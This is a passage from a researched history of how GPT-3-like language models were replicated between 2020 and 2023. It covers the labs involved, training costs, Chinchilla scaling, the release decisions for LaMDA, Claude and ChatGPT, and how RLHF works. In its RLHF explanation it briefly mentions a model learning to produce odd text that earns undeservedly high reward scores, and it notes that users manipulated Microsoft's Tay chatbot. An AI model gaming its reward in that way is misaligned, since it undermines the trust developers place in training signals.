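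The delay misled people trying to follow the field. In September 2021, 73 forecasters in a prediction contest estimated the best score any system would reach on MMLU. Their average forecast was 57.1% for June 2022 and 63.4% for June 2023. Gopher, which DeepMind had finished training nine months before these forecasts, could already score 60.0%.

Other developers also had to wait for DeepMind's technical advice. DeepMind had stored Gopher's parameters in a compact number format, and many of the adjustments during training were so small that rounding erased them. As a result, large parts of the network stopped changing for long stretches. In its paper on Gopher, DeepMind explained the mistake, recommended keeping a second, more precise copy of the parameters, and said it would not make the model public.

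### Did Google and DeepMind lack the means or the conviction?

Neither company had a model like GPT-3 in May 2020 because, according to Cottier, they weren't convinced it would be worth the cost. The evidence that they could have built one is strong. Google had already trained its chatbot Meena with about a third as much compute as GPT-3 used, and it designs its own chips. Iulia Turc, a former engineer at Google Research, told Cottier that such laboratories "clearly had the resources" before OpenAI built GPT-3, but that she could not tell whether it would have been a priority.

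The evidence is more mixed on whether GPT-3 convinced other companies to scale up their language models. Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, said that DeepMind began scaling up its models soon after he arrived, months before OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. He said his colleagues wanted models that could communicate well with people for use in safety research. But he also said that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

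Researchers outside OpenAI also noticed that larger models improved predictably. Ganguli and colleagues trace the observation to earlier work on translation and speech recognition, and Rae and colleagues credit a second group with finding similar laws independently. Turc thought GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not a surprise.

These accounts fit together if researchers at both companies already expected larger models to work, and the people who controlled the budget became convinced when they saw GPT-3. Training a model like Gopher occupied thousands of chips for more than a month, and other teams presumably wanted those chips. Irving's mention of an organisational push also suggests a change in priorities rather than a new discovery. But he and Turc are only two witnesses, and neither described how their company made the decision.

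Cottier guesses that GPT-3 brought forward the work at both Google and DeepMind by 6 months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He started from his estimate that GPT-3 came 11 months earlier than experts expected, then shortened it because Turc had not been surprised and because the leading companies had been taking more interest in language models since 2018. He widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about either company's plans.

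He based his guess that nobody else would have matched OpenAI's results for another six months on this estimate, so it is not separate evidence. The estimate also doesn't separate the paper's effect from the effects of the July 2020 publicity or of anything people at rival companies had heard earlier. It is reasonable to believe that GPT-3 hurried DeepMind and Google, but the number of months is little more than a guess.

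Google's record is a better guide than DeepMind's seven months to how fast a surprised competitor can respond, because DeepMind had started before GPT-3's paper appeared. By September 2021 Google had trained the 137-billion-parameter model behind LaMDA, which probably performed worse than GPT-3. Cottier estimates that Google took about 18 months after GPT-3's paper to finish developing a better model, PaLM. Google announced PaLM in April 2022, nearly two years after the paper.

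Once Google decided to compete, it trained PaLM, which had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 and took eight times as much computation. Google ran its chips at 46% of their top speed by one measure and 58% by another, better than any other project Cottier knew of. A company that could do this in 2021 could very likely have trained a model like GPT-3 in 2020, which is the best evidence for Cottier's claim that Google had lacked conviction.

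Google and DeepMind had the same parent company, Alphabet, and DeepMind had trained Gopher in a Google data centre. So Alphabet already owned a better model than GPT-3 while Google's larger laboratory was still catching up.

### What it cost to follow

AI21 Labs had far less money than Google. It had raised $34.5 million by the time it announced Jurassic-1 in August 2021, and the model must have cost a noticeable part of that. AI21 had withheld its best text generator in 2019, but it sold access to Jurassic-1 through an API, in direct competition with OpenAI. In DeepMind's comparisons, Jurassic-1 was generally a little better than GPT-3 at predicting text.

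AI21, a small company, could attempt this partly because Nvidia published the kind of software that OpenAI had kept private. In April 2021 Nvidia researchers explained how to combine several ways of splitting up a model so that it could run on thousands of GPUs, and they released the code for free as part of Megatron-LM. AI21 used Megatron-LM along with DeepSpeed, a similar tool from Microsoft. Cottier estimates that AI21 finished training Jurassic-1 in about June 2021.

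Nvidia and Microsoft also used these tools for Megatron-Turing NLG, which had three times as many parameters as GPT-3. They took part of the training text from the Pile, a collection that EleutherAI had published. Microsoft held an exclusive licence to GPT-3 at the time, so it was paying for OpenAI's large models while developing its own. Despite its size, Megatron-Turing NLG was not the best model of 2021. It was slightly ahead of Gopher on three tests of common sense, but scored only 47.9% on the high-school reading test where Gopher scored 71.6%.

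Cottier used a simple formula to show how much a team's skill affects the cost of a model like GPT-3:

cost = R × K × D / U

R is what the final training run would cost at the full rental price if the chips always worked at top speed. For GPT-3's computation on the GPUs of 2022, R is about $0.82 million. K accounts for experiments and failed runs, so K = 2 means they cost as much as the final run. D is the fraction of the rental price that the developer pays, which is lower for a company with its own machines. U is the fraction of the chips' top speed that the team achieves.

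For an excellent laboratory with its own data centre:

$0.82 million × 2 × 0.3 / 0.5 ≈ $1.0 million

For a small team that rents its GPUs for a year and makes more mistakes:

$0.82 million × 5 × 0.63 / 0.3 ≈ $8.6 million

The same model costs the small team nearly nine times as much. Cottier concludes, in round numbers, that in May 2022 only three to seven laboratories could have built it for $2 million, while four people with two years of combined experience could have done so with $10 million. He admits that the formula is crude. For example, it assumes that a more skilled team gets proportionally more out of its chips.

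These sums also depend on the GPUs available in 2022, which were up to six times as efficient for this work as the ones OpenAI had used. OpenAI's final training run had cost about $12 million. Companies that came after OpenAI therefore paid less for the same computation, and the most experienced of them paid the least.

This was still cheap compared with large scientific projects such as the Large Hadron Collider, which cost $5 billion to build, as Ganguli and colleagues point out. But universities pay for such machines jointly and over many years, and no university had the money or the engineers to train a model like GPT-3 alone. Cottier is 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model up to September 2022 came from a company that did AI research and had more than $10 million, or from a partnership with one.

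### China and South Korea

People in East Asia noticed GPT-3 early. In 2020, searches for it made up a larger share of all Google searches in China than in any other country. South Korea came second, with a third of China's share, and the United States was seventeenth. The Chinese figure is unreliable because Google's search engine is blocked there, and people who get around the block are probably more technical than most. South Korea's ranking is better evidence of the region's early interest.

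Naver, which runs South Korea's most popular search engine, started using a new supercomputer in October 2020 and announced its HyperCLOVA model seven months later. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 mostly on English, so a Korean company could offer its own customers something better without beating OpenAI overall. Naver had assets of about $13 billion and could easily afford the computing, which Cottier estimates cost $1 million to $10 million for models like this.

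In China, state-backed laboratories helped provide the computing. Huawei developed PanGu-alpha with Peking University, the start-up Recurrent AI and the government-sponsored Peng Cheng Laboratory. Peng Cheng also supplied computing for Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan. Other government-sponsored institutes, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, have supported AI projects with money or machines. Cottier found no sign of such help for Yuan 1.0, which the server maker Inspur built.

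The partners needed each other because a state laboratory could provide a supercomputer but would have struggled to hire engineers who had trained large models. Companies offered those engineers better pay and less bureaucracy. Cottier found no GPT-3-like model, in China or elsewhere, that a government laboratory had built alone, though he notes that an intelligence agency could have done so in secret.

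It is hard to say how good the Chinese models were compared with GPT-3, because their builders trained them mainly on Chinese text and tested them on Chinese questions. Cottier judged Yuan 1.0 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan to be about as good in Chinese as GPT-3 was in English, but based this mainly on the similar amount of computation used to train them. PanGu-alpha shows that a large model has not necessarily had much training.

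GLM-130B, which Tsinghua University announced in August 2022, allows a better comparison because it works in both English and Chinese. Zhipu AI, a Chinese start-up, provided 96 servers with eight GPUs each, and training began in May. The developers reported that the model beat GPT-3 by about one percentage point on MMLU and by four on LAMBADA. They chose which results to emphasise, but Cottier thought it was probably the better model overall. A Chinese university and a start-up had caught up with GPT-3, including in English, a little over two years after OpenAI's paper.

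### The people who left OpenAI

Anthropic began with people who already knew how OpenAI had built GPT-3. Eight of the 31 people who wrote the GPT-3 paper also co-wrote Ganguli's paper from Anthropic. They include Tom Brown, the first author on GPT-3, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had led the work on scaling. Jack Clark, who had spoken for OpenAI's policy team during the argument over GPT-2, also left OpenAI, as did Dario Amodei, who became Anthropic's chief executive.

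By February 2022 Anthropic had built an experimental assistant on a model with 52 billion parameters. The model was less than a third the size of GPT-3 and too small to be included in Anthropic's own timeline of rival models. Some outsiders have guessed that Anthropic matched GPT-3 internally by mid-2021, but the company published nothing at the time that would settle the question.

Of the two main obstacles that Cottier found, Anthropic faced only the cost of computing, since it had experienced engineers from its first day.

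## The attempts to build an openly available GPT-3, 2020 to 2022

While companies caught up with GPT-3 and kept their weights private, volunteers at EleutherAI tried to build a version that anyone could download. They began in July 2020, and their largest model had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. In 2022 Meta gave approved researchers its own full-size version, and a project that used French public computers released a model of the same size to everyone. It is doubtful whether either was as good as GPT-3.

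### Volunteers with borrowed chips

EleutherAI began on Discord, a chat service. It names Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao as its founders. Leahy could still use the TPUs that Google had lent him for his copy of GPT-2, and the founders wanted to see how far they could get with them. In a history of its first year, EleutherAI (2021) wrote that the founders had not expected to get very far, but that it was the height of the pandemic and they had nothing better to do. Those who joined them included undergraduates, a web developer and a doctoral student. One member became curious because he was annoyed that he had no access to OpenAI's API.

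OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text, so EleutherAI assembled its own and called it the Pile. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes it as about 825 gigabytes of text from 22 sources, including scientific papers, books, film subtitles, computer code and emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. According to VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI's GPT-3*, ten members curated it, working unpaid for months. Removing duplicates from the web pages alone took several days of computing. EleutherAI published the Pile on New Year's Day 2021.

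Other developers soon used the Pile, which volunteers had assembled to build an open GPT-3. Some of these developers, such as Microsoft and Nvidia, kept their own models closed. AI21 Labs privately confirmed to Black and colleagues that it had trained Jurassic-1, a commercial rival to GPT-3, on the Pile.

The day after publishing the Pile, EleutherAI announced that CoreWeave, a young company renting out Nvidia GPUs, would provide free hardware for a model as large as GPT-3. In return, EleutherAI promised to publish the weights, to try to distil the model into a smaller one and, as Leahy told VentureBeat, to "thank them very loudly". CoreWeave, which was just starting its cloud business, got a demanding test of its hardware and learned what customers with large models would need.

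### GPT-Neo and GPT-J

While it waited for CoreWeave's GPUs, EleutherAI used its Google chips to train two practice models, called GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. It left them on a hard drive for months because its members did not think anyone would care about models so small. EleutherAI released the models on 21 March 2021, and people soon downloaded them more than 100,000 times.

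In June Ben Wang and other members released GPT-J, which had 6 billion parameters. Wang had helped write new training code for it, again for Google's chips. EleutherAI found GPT-J about as good as the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Anyone could therefore download a model comparable to that version about a year after OpenAI's paper, but the 175-billion-parameter version took at least twice as long to match. OpenAI had withheld the weights of both, so the larger one took longer mainly because it cost more to train.

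### Why GPT-NeoX stopped at 20 billion parameters

By July 2021 EleutherAI had code that it believed could train a model with 175 billion parameters. It did not have the chips, because a worldwide GPU shortage had delayed CoreWeave's new cluster. When the cluster was ready, the group trained on 96 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs. Each performed about 117 trillion operations per second, so repeating GPT-3's computation would have taken:

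3.14E+23 / (96 × 1.17E+14) ≈ 2.8E+7 seconds, or nearly 11 months

A model with 20 billion parameters was feasible. EleutherAI trained it on 400 billion tokens, which comes to:

6 × 20 billion × 400 billion ≈ 4.8E+22 FLOP

That is about 15% of GPT-3's training compute and less than half of Cottier's threshold for a GPT-3-like model. The group wanted to keep many snapshots of the partly trained model but had set aside too little storage for them. Someone had to move the files by hand, and the training run crashed whenever everyone forgot.

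EleutherAI finished training GPT-NeoX-20B in January 2022. It held back the weights for a week to thank the donors of its computing power, then released them on 9 February (EleutherAI, 2022). The model was the largest of its kind that anyone could download. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, it got 72% right, compared with 75% for the largest GPT-3. On the MMLU exam questions, without examples in the prompt, it scored 29% and GPT-3 scored 33%, while random guessing would score 25%. EleutherAI later found a software bug that had lowered some of its model's scores.

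EleutherAI did not go on to train a larger model. Leahy left to found Conjecture, a company working on AI safety, while Gao and Wang joined OpenAI. EleutherAI explained that volunteers won't do boring work, and that it had been teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for free. By the end of 2022 other developers had released larger models, and EleutherAI turned to studying how models work, which it said had always been its aim.

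Some members also feared where the technology was heading. One compared the group's work to a Manhattan Project with almost no money, run by "random nobodies from the internet", in a world with five Soviet Unions. Leahy wanted an organisation that could oblige its staff to keep dangerous findings private, which an open Discord server could not do. EleutherAI defended its releases by arguing that its models were too far behind the best ones to speed up progress much, and that safety researchers needed models they could examine from the inside. This defence was reasonable for the models themselves, since Google and DeepMind already had much better ones. But it did not cover the Pile, which companies used to train larger models, or the engineers who learned their trade at EleutherAI and then joined OpenAI.

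### Meta's copy

Meta had the money that EleutherAI lacked. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) set out to match GPT-3's size and performance so that researchers could study such a model directly. By Cottier's count, a core team of 11 people produced OPT-175B in 78 days. OpenAI had needed 25 people and 92 days for GPT-3.

The team was quick partly because it reused existing work. It followed most of OpenAI's published settings, used GPT-2's tokenizer and based part of its training code on Nvidia's Megatron-LM. It trained on parts of the Pile, along with news articles, books and Reddit conversations.

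Meta trained the model on 992 A100 GPUs. At the speed Zhang's group reported, the computation would have taken about 25 days if nothing had gone wrong, and Cottier estimates that it took 33. Because of broken hardware, the team replaced over 100 machines and restarted the run by hand at least 35 times. The software restarted it automatically about 70 more times. The loss also shot up several times. When this happened, the engineers returned to an earlier snapshot and resumed training with the program making smaller adjustments. Meta published the logbook recording all this, although companies usually keep such practical knowledge to themselves.

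Cottier estimates that the final run cost $1.7 million, a seventh of his estimate for GPT-3. Most of the saving came from newer GPUs. Cottier adds that Meta seems to have used its chips more efficiently, running them at 47% of their top speed compared with a reported 21% for GPT-3, though developers may measure this differently.

OPT-175B scored about 2% below GPT-3 on average over 14 benchmarks, but some differences were larger. Zhang and colleagues found that it roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and fell behind on three, and that it lagged further when the prompt contained examples. It was also more likely than GPT-3 to produce abusive text, probably because so much of its training text came from unmoderated social media. If a user gave it an instruction, it tended to write a conversation beginning with the instruction instead of carrying it out. In January 2023 Cottier added a note that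 OPT-175B was very likely significantly worse than GPT-3 overall.

Anyone could download the versions with up to 66 billion parameters. Researchers at universities, public bodies, civil society groups and industrial laboratories had to apply for the full model, and the licence forbade commercial use. Meta's researchers wanted others to study the model's faults before companies built products on it. Cottier guessed that about 1,000 people could qualify for access in the first year, with a 90% interval of 200 to 3,000.

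### BLOOM and GLM-130B

BigScience, a large research collaboration that was not a legal entity, went further than Meta. The AI company Hugging Face started it with two French public computing bodies, GENCI and IDRIS. French research agencies contributed computing time worth about €3 million on Jean Zay, a state supercomputer. A few dozen people helped design the model, but Stas Bekman of Hugging Face, who led much of the development, told Cottier that only about three did the engineering.

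BigScience released BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, in July 2022 and let anyone download it. Like EleutherAI and Meta, BigScience objected that only a few industrial laboratories had full access to large language models. In the same note about OPT-175B, Cottier wrote that BLOOM, too, was very likely to be significantly worse than GPT-3. As with GPT-2, OpenAI's secrecy had helped provoke people into building open alternatives, but this time they needed a public supercomputer or the resources of a company the size of Meta.

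GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University, was probably better than GPT-3, but it is less clear who could get it. Tsinghua announced in August 2022 that the weights were publicly available. When Cottier checked in October, he found an application form much like Meta's. His check is better evidence than Rethink Priorities' summary of his work, which in one place lists GLM-130B among the models anyone could download and in another mentions the need for approval.

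### How long people waited for an equal model

The answer depends on who wanted the weights and how strictly "equal" is defined. The table counts time from OpenAI's May 2020 paper. The lenient standard includes any model of about GPT-3's size that seemed comparable when it came out. The strict standard includes only models that were probably at least as good as GPT-3.

| Who could download it | Lenient standard | Strict standard |
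|---|---|---|
| Approved researchers | OPT-175B, May 2022, about 23 months | GLM-130B, August 2022, about 26 months |
| Anyone | BLOOM, July 2022, about 25 months | Probably none by mid-November 2022, more than 29 months |

The strict column better shows how long OpenAI's decision kept GPT-3's abilities from other people, given what Cottier later concluded about OPT-175B and BLOOM. The lenient column is more relevant to researchers who wanted to see how a model of that size works, because they did not need one quite as good as GPT-3.

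### How much money a given level of skill required

Cottier's cost formula also shows how efficient a developer had to be on a given budget. It starts from the price of GPT-3's computation on rented GPUs that always run at top speed. That computation was 3.14E+8 petaFLOP, where one petaFLOP is a million billion operations, and in 2022 an A100 rented from Google cost about $0.0026 per petaFLOP, or roughly $2.90 an hour:

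3.14E+8 × $0.0026 ≈ $0.82 million

A developer can afford to train the model only if the developer's efficiency is at least $0.82 million divided by its budget. Efficiency is utilisation / (overhead × discount), where overhead covers experiments and failed runs and discount is the fraction of the rental price the developer pays.

| Budget | Efficiency needed | A developer that could manage it | Its efficiency |
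|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.82 | 50% utilisation, overhead of 2, pays 30% of the rental price | 0.83 |
| $3 million | 0.27 | 40% utilisation, overhead of 4, pays 35% | 0.29 |
| $10 million | 0.08 | 30% utilisation, overhead of 5, pays 63% | 0.10 |

A developer with $1 million has almost no room for error. It has to own its machines, run its chips about as efficiently as Google did for PaLM, and use no more computation on experiments and failed runs than on the final run. If experiments and failed runs use twice as much computation as the final run, the cost rises to about $1.5 million. A developer with $10 million can rent its chips, run them at less than a third of their top speed, and still spend four-fifths of its computation on experiments and failed runs.

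These are illustrations, and Cottier gave different figures in different places. His example assumes a top laboratory has a budget of $1 million, but Rethink Priorities puts the budget at about $2 million, with a 90% interval of $0.5 million to $5 million.

EleutherAI's record suggests that money held it back more than skill did. It reached 37.5% utilisation on GPT-NeoX-20B and spent only a third of its computation on preliminary work, which makes the overhead 1.5. If it could have trained a full GPT-3 as efficiently, at the 63% price Google charged for a one-year commitment, the bill would have been:

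$0.82 million × 0.63 × 1.5 / 0.375 ≈ $2.1 million

That figure is probably too low, because a model nine times larger is harder to train. Stella Biderman, one of the project's leaders, told Cottier that the group "probably got a bit lucky" given how little testing it did. But even $2 million was far more than the volunteers, who had paid nothing for their computing, could afford.

Running a finished model initially costs less than developing one. Cottier estimated that generating as much text as 1% of Twitter's yearly output would cost about $160,000 in computing. He put the largest worthwhile use of a GPT-3-like model at $2.6 million, about 20% of the cost of developing one. In February 2023 he added a correction to the post comparing these costs, *GPT-3-like models are now much easier to access and deploy*, saying he now thought that companies spend much more computation on serving users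 of the most successful commercial models than on developing them. He cited Facebook, where running finished models took about 70% of the power capacity for AI. He still considered development the greater barrier, because a developer must pay for a whole training run before it has a usable model but can gradually add machines to serve users.

### Chinchilla's cheaper recipe

In March 2022 DeepMind showed that developers of GPT-3-like models had been using computation inefficiently. Kaplan's group had advised developers to spend extra computation mainly on more parameters, so most kept to about 300 billion tokens of text while their models grew from 175 billion parameters to 530 billion. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 smaller models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate. With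 ten times the computation, a developer should use about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much text.

In one of their three methods, the researchers fixed the amount of computation and used that amount to train each of several models of different sizes. The smallest models could not learn enough, and the largest used up the computation before they had been trained on enough text. Models between these extremes had the lowest loss. The researchers repeated this for nine amounts of computation to find how the best size changed. All three methods gave similar answers.

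Hoffmann's group attributed Kaplan's different result partly to the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights. Developers usually lower it gradually over the whole run, because small adjustments at the end improve the model. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for runs of every length and measured some models partway through, before the adjustments became small. Those models looked worse than they would have if the schedule had been set to end there. Many of Kaplan's models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

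For the third method, DeepMind's researchers fitted a formula to their results. With N for parameters and T for tokens, it is:

L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / T^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because no model can predict every word. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on too little text. Cottier used the formula to find the least computation needed to match GPT-3's predicted loss.

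| | GPT-3 | Cheapest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 15 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.17 trillion |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Penalty for limited text | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Training compute | 3.15E+23 FLOP | 1.05E+23 FLOP |

GPT-3 was so large that adding parameters would hardly have improved its predictions, but training it on more text would have. The smaller model loses a little accuracy because of its size, but the extra text makes up for it, and training takes a third of the computation. It is also less than a tenth as large, so it would cost much less to run and could be trained with simpler software.

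DeepMind tested its recipe on a larger scale by training Chinchilla, which used about the same computation as Gopher but had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 of the test's 57 subjects. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have seen some of the test material. They also had only these two large models to compare. Still, Chinchilla did better on so many kinds of test that leaked questions are unlikely to explain the result.

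Two models with equal loss can differ on particular tasks, so Cottier's threefold saving is approximate. He estimated that the final training run for a GPT-3 equivalent would cost about $1 million on machines rented without a discount. He guessed that around 20 more developers would build such a model by August 2024, or about 100 if skill were no obstacle.

DeepMind did not release Chinchilla's weights, but its paper explained the method, which was to train a smaller model on more text. Meta had finished training OPT-175B before the paper came out, so it had already paid for a less efficient design. EleutherAI arrived at the better ratio of text to model size by accident. GPT-NeoX-20B was still improving after one pass through the Pile, so the group continued into a second and ended with 20 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3. *Agentic Large Language Models* draws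 the same ratio from DeepMind's work as a rule of thumb. The rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a developer that expects many users may prefer an even smaller model trained on even more text, because it is cheaper to run.

### What helped and what got in the way

Computing power was the largest obstacle. Rethink Priorities estimates that an average project to build a GPT-3-like model spends 16 times as much on computing as on salaries, though the 90% interval runs from 3 to 81 times. EleutherAI, BigScience and Tsinghua each depended on a sponsor for chips, and the sponsor's machines roughly determined how far each project got.

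The second factor was skill. EleutherAI had already trained several smaller models by the time it started on GPT-NeoX-20B. Biderman told Cottier that the group had also spent a lot of time talking to researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers at companies that withheld their own models were therefore advising a group that was building an open one.

Published work saved less, and Cottier's estimates of how much have wide intervals.

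| What was or was not published | Estimated effect | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training code, withheld | Delayed EleutherAI by two months | One to six months |
| | Delayed Meta by two weeks | One to six weeks |
| Large datasets and the code to prepare them, unavailable | Delayed EleutherAI by four weeks | One to ten weeks |
| GPT-3's hyperparameters, published | Saved EleutherAI two weeks, or one month | Zero to six weeks, or zero to three months |

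The last row has two answers because Cottier's full post gives two weeks and the summary gives one month, without explaining the difference. OpenAI had not published settings for a model with 20 billion parameters, and Black and colleagues did not have enough computing power to test many, so they chose a learning rate between those of OpenAI's 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions. Cottier estimates that the published settings were worth about $440,000 in computing for a full-size copy of GPT-3, with an interval of $68,000 to $1.6 million.

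By these estimates, training code ranks third, after computing and skill, followed by data and hyperparameters in an uncertain order. Cottier rates published details of methods above code because he cares most about the leading laboratories, which have good code of their own. By his numbers, though, code matters more than those details for a small group. EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience all used Megatron-LM, as AI21 had. Sid Black found it and DeepSpeed frustrating to work with, but told Cottier that Megatron-LM was "really fast" and that he was glad to have both.

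Data was at first a small obstacle, because a few unpaid people could gather enough text to train a model like GPT-3. It became a larger obstacle once Chinchilla showed that smaller models trained on more text made better use of compute. The cheapest equivalent of GPT-3 then needed about four times as much text as the Pile contained.

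## ChatGPT and the contest among a few companies, 2022 to 2023

By the middle of 2022, Google and Anthropic each had a chatbot built on a large language model, but neither was available to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within four months both companies had released theirs. Over the same period, the leading developers began to publish much less about how they built their models.

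### Why Google held back LaMDA

Google's chatbot, LaMDA, grew out of Meena, which the company had described in January 2020. Daniel De Freitas had started Meena as a side project, and Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, joined him to build a larger version. LaMDA had 137 billion parameters and, according to AIwire (2023), was trained on 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web pages. In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented two recorded conversations in which LaMDA answered questions, first as Pluto and then as a paper aeroplane.

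De Freitas and Shazeer asked Google to give outside researchers access to their chatbot, build it into the company's voice assistant and put a demonstration online. Executives turned them down, at least once because the program did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness, according to *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal investigation from March 2023 reprinted by Fox Business. Pichai asked the two men to stay but would not promise a release. They left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, whose chatbots play characters such as Socrates. In August 2022 Google began to let consumers try a limited version of LaMDA through an app called AI Test Kitchen (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

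There is good evidence that people at Google worried about safety. Iulia Turc, the former Google engineer, told Cottier that "ethical concerns were the single most important reason" for withholding language models, including LaMDA. She knew this could sound like public relations, but said that everyone in her management chain was genuinely worried about misuse. She had already left Google when she gave this account in 2022, and few people yet blamed the company for being late, but she could speak only for the managers she knew.

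Google's researchers had reported in *LaMDA* (2022) that larger versions of the chatbot did better on every measure but remained far behind humans on safety and on "groundedness", the extent to which a reader could check its claims against a known source. Fine-tuning on human-labelled examples helped, as did letting the model consult a search system.

The evidence that Google feared for its reputation is at least as good, because its leaders said so. In December 2022 Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, told staff that a company of Google's size had to move "conservatively" because of the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, told Kantrowitz much the same in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*. He recalled that executives were troubled by Tay, a Microsoft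 chatbot that users had manipulated into praising Hitler in 2016.

A third possible motive was to protect search advertising, which brought in most of the $283 billion that Google's parent company earned in 2022. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was at Google at the time, recalled that about half of his colleagues were harsh sceptics. He lists their objections in ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*, including invented answers and damage to the search business. This is weaker evidence because Suleyman was describing office arguments, not a decision by the executives, and he ran AI at Microsoft by the time he gave this account.

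These motives are hard to separate, since a chatbot that gives someone dangerous advice both harms the user and embarrasses the company. Most of the witnesses had left Google frustrated, and some had founded competing companies, so they may overrate what they left behind. When Google did release a chatbot based on LaMDA, it soon replaced the model with a stronger one.

### Why Anthropic held back Claude

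Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company generally did not publish work on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It began offering Claude once "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had narrowed.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a fuller reason in a podcast interview in February 2026. According to NDTV, he said a release might have pushed other companies to launch their own models without proper safety checks. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him calling the decision "very commercially expensive".

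Anthropic's safety motive is more believable because waiting put the company at a disadvantage. But both accounts come from Anthropic and date from after ChatGPT's success, when a reputation for restraint had become valuable to it. Anthropic was also about a year old when it trained Claude, and it would have needed a lot of computing power to serve the public. Nobody outside the company has published a comparison of that early Claude with ChatGPT, so it is unclear how much of a lead Anthropic gave up.

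### Two weeks to build ChatGPT

At OpenAI, some staff were developing a "super-assistant", and the co-founder John Schulman was separately working on a chat interface. The company considered launching an assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4, its next large model. It changed its plans in mid-November 2022, according to four people interviewed for Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), which Inside Retail republished in full. OpenAI had heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, ordered staff to get one ready as fast as they could, which gave them about two weeks.

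If this account is right, Anthropic helped start the race it wanted to avoid, without releasing anything. The sources are anonymous and were recalling events more than three years old. When they spoke, both companies were preparing to sell shares, and journalists had a strong interest in their feud. But there are four sources, and testimony from former OpenAI directors also suggests haste.

That testimony comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in the spring of 2026. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's non-profit board, said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release happening without any word to it (The Standard, *In OpenAI trial former technology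 chief says Altman sowed chaos*). Neither is a neutral witness, since Toner had clashed with Altman, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. But both said the board was not told about the launch beforehand.

Zilis also testified that in OpenAI's early years its leaders often discussed how to avoid starting an arms race, California Insider reported. The court did not have to decide whether ChatGPT broke with that aim. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims.

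OpenAI's staff did not expect ChatGPT to have a large effect. They called it a "low-key research preview", and many people at the company did not notice the launch. Some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to a press account quoted by Willison (2023), but a million people had used it after five days. The Swiss bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

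### What was new about it

OpenAI built ChatGPT on an existing model from its GPT-3.5 series, an improved line of GPT-3 models. It had finished training that model in early 2022. It then fine-tuned the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique it had already used that year to make its API models follow instructions.

The technique has three steps. First, contractors write good answers to sample requests, and the developer fine-tunes the model to imitate them. Next, the model produces several answers to the same request, and contractors rank them. A second network, called the reward model, learns from these rankings to give each answer a score r. The scores are meant to predict which of two answers, A or B, a person would prefer:

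probability of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.6, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 80% of the time. In the last step, the language model answers thousands of new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and the training program adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point. Without this penalty, it may learn to write strange text that gets higher scores than it deserves.

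This training made models seem much more useful. In OpenAI's tests in early 2022, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

The product changed more than the model did. GPT-3's users paid by the amount of text and had to write prompts that a text-predictor would continue in a helpful way. ChatGPT was a free website where anyone with an account could type a question, object to the answer and get a correction. This worked because the program fed the earlier conversation back into the model each time. OpenAI released a closely related model through its API in the same week, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed. ChatGPT still had serious faults, since it invented facts and, unlike LaMDA, could not look anything up.

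### How rivals responded

| Date | Company | Response | Days after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Google | Declares a "code red" and reassigns staff | Within a month |
| 23 January 2023 | Microsoft | Announces a new investment in OpenAI, reportedly $10 billion | 54 |
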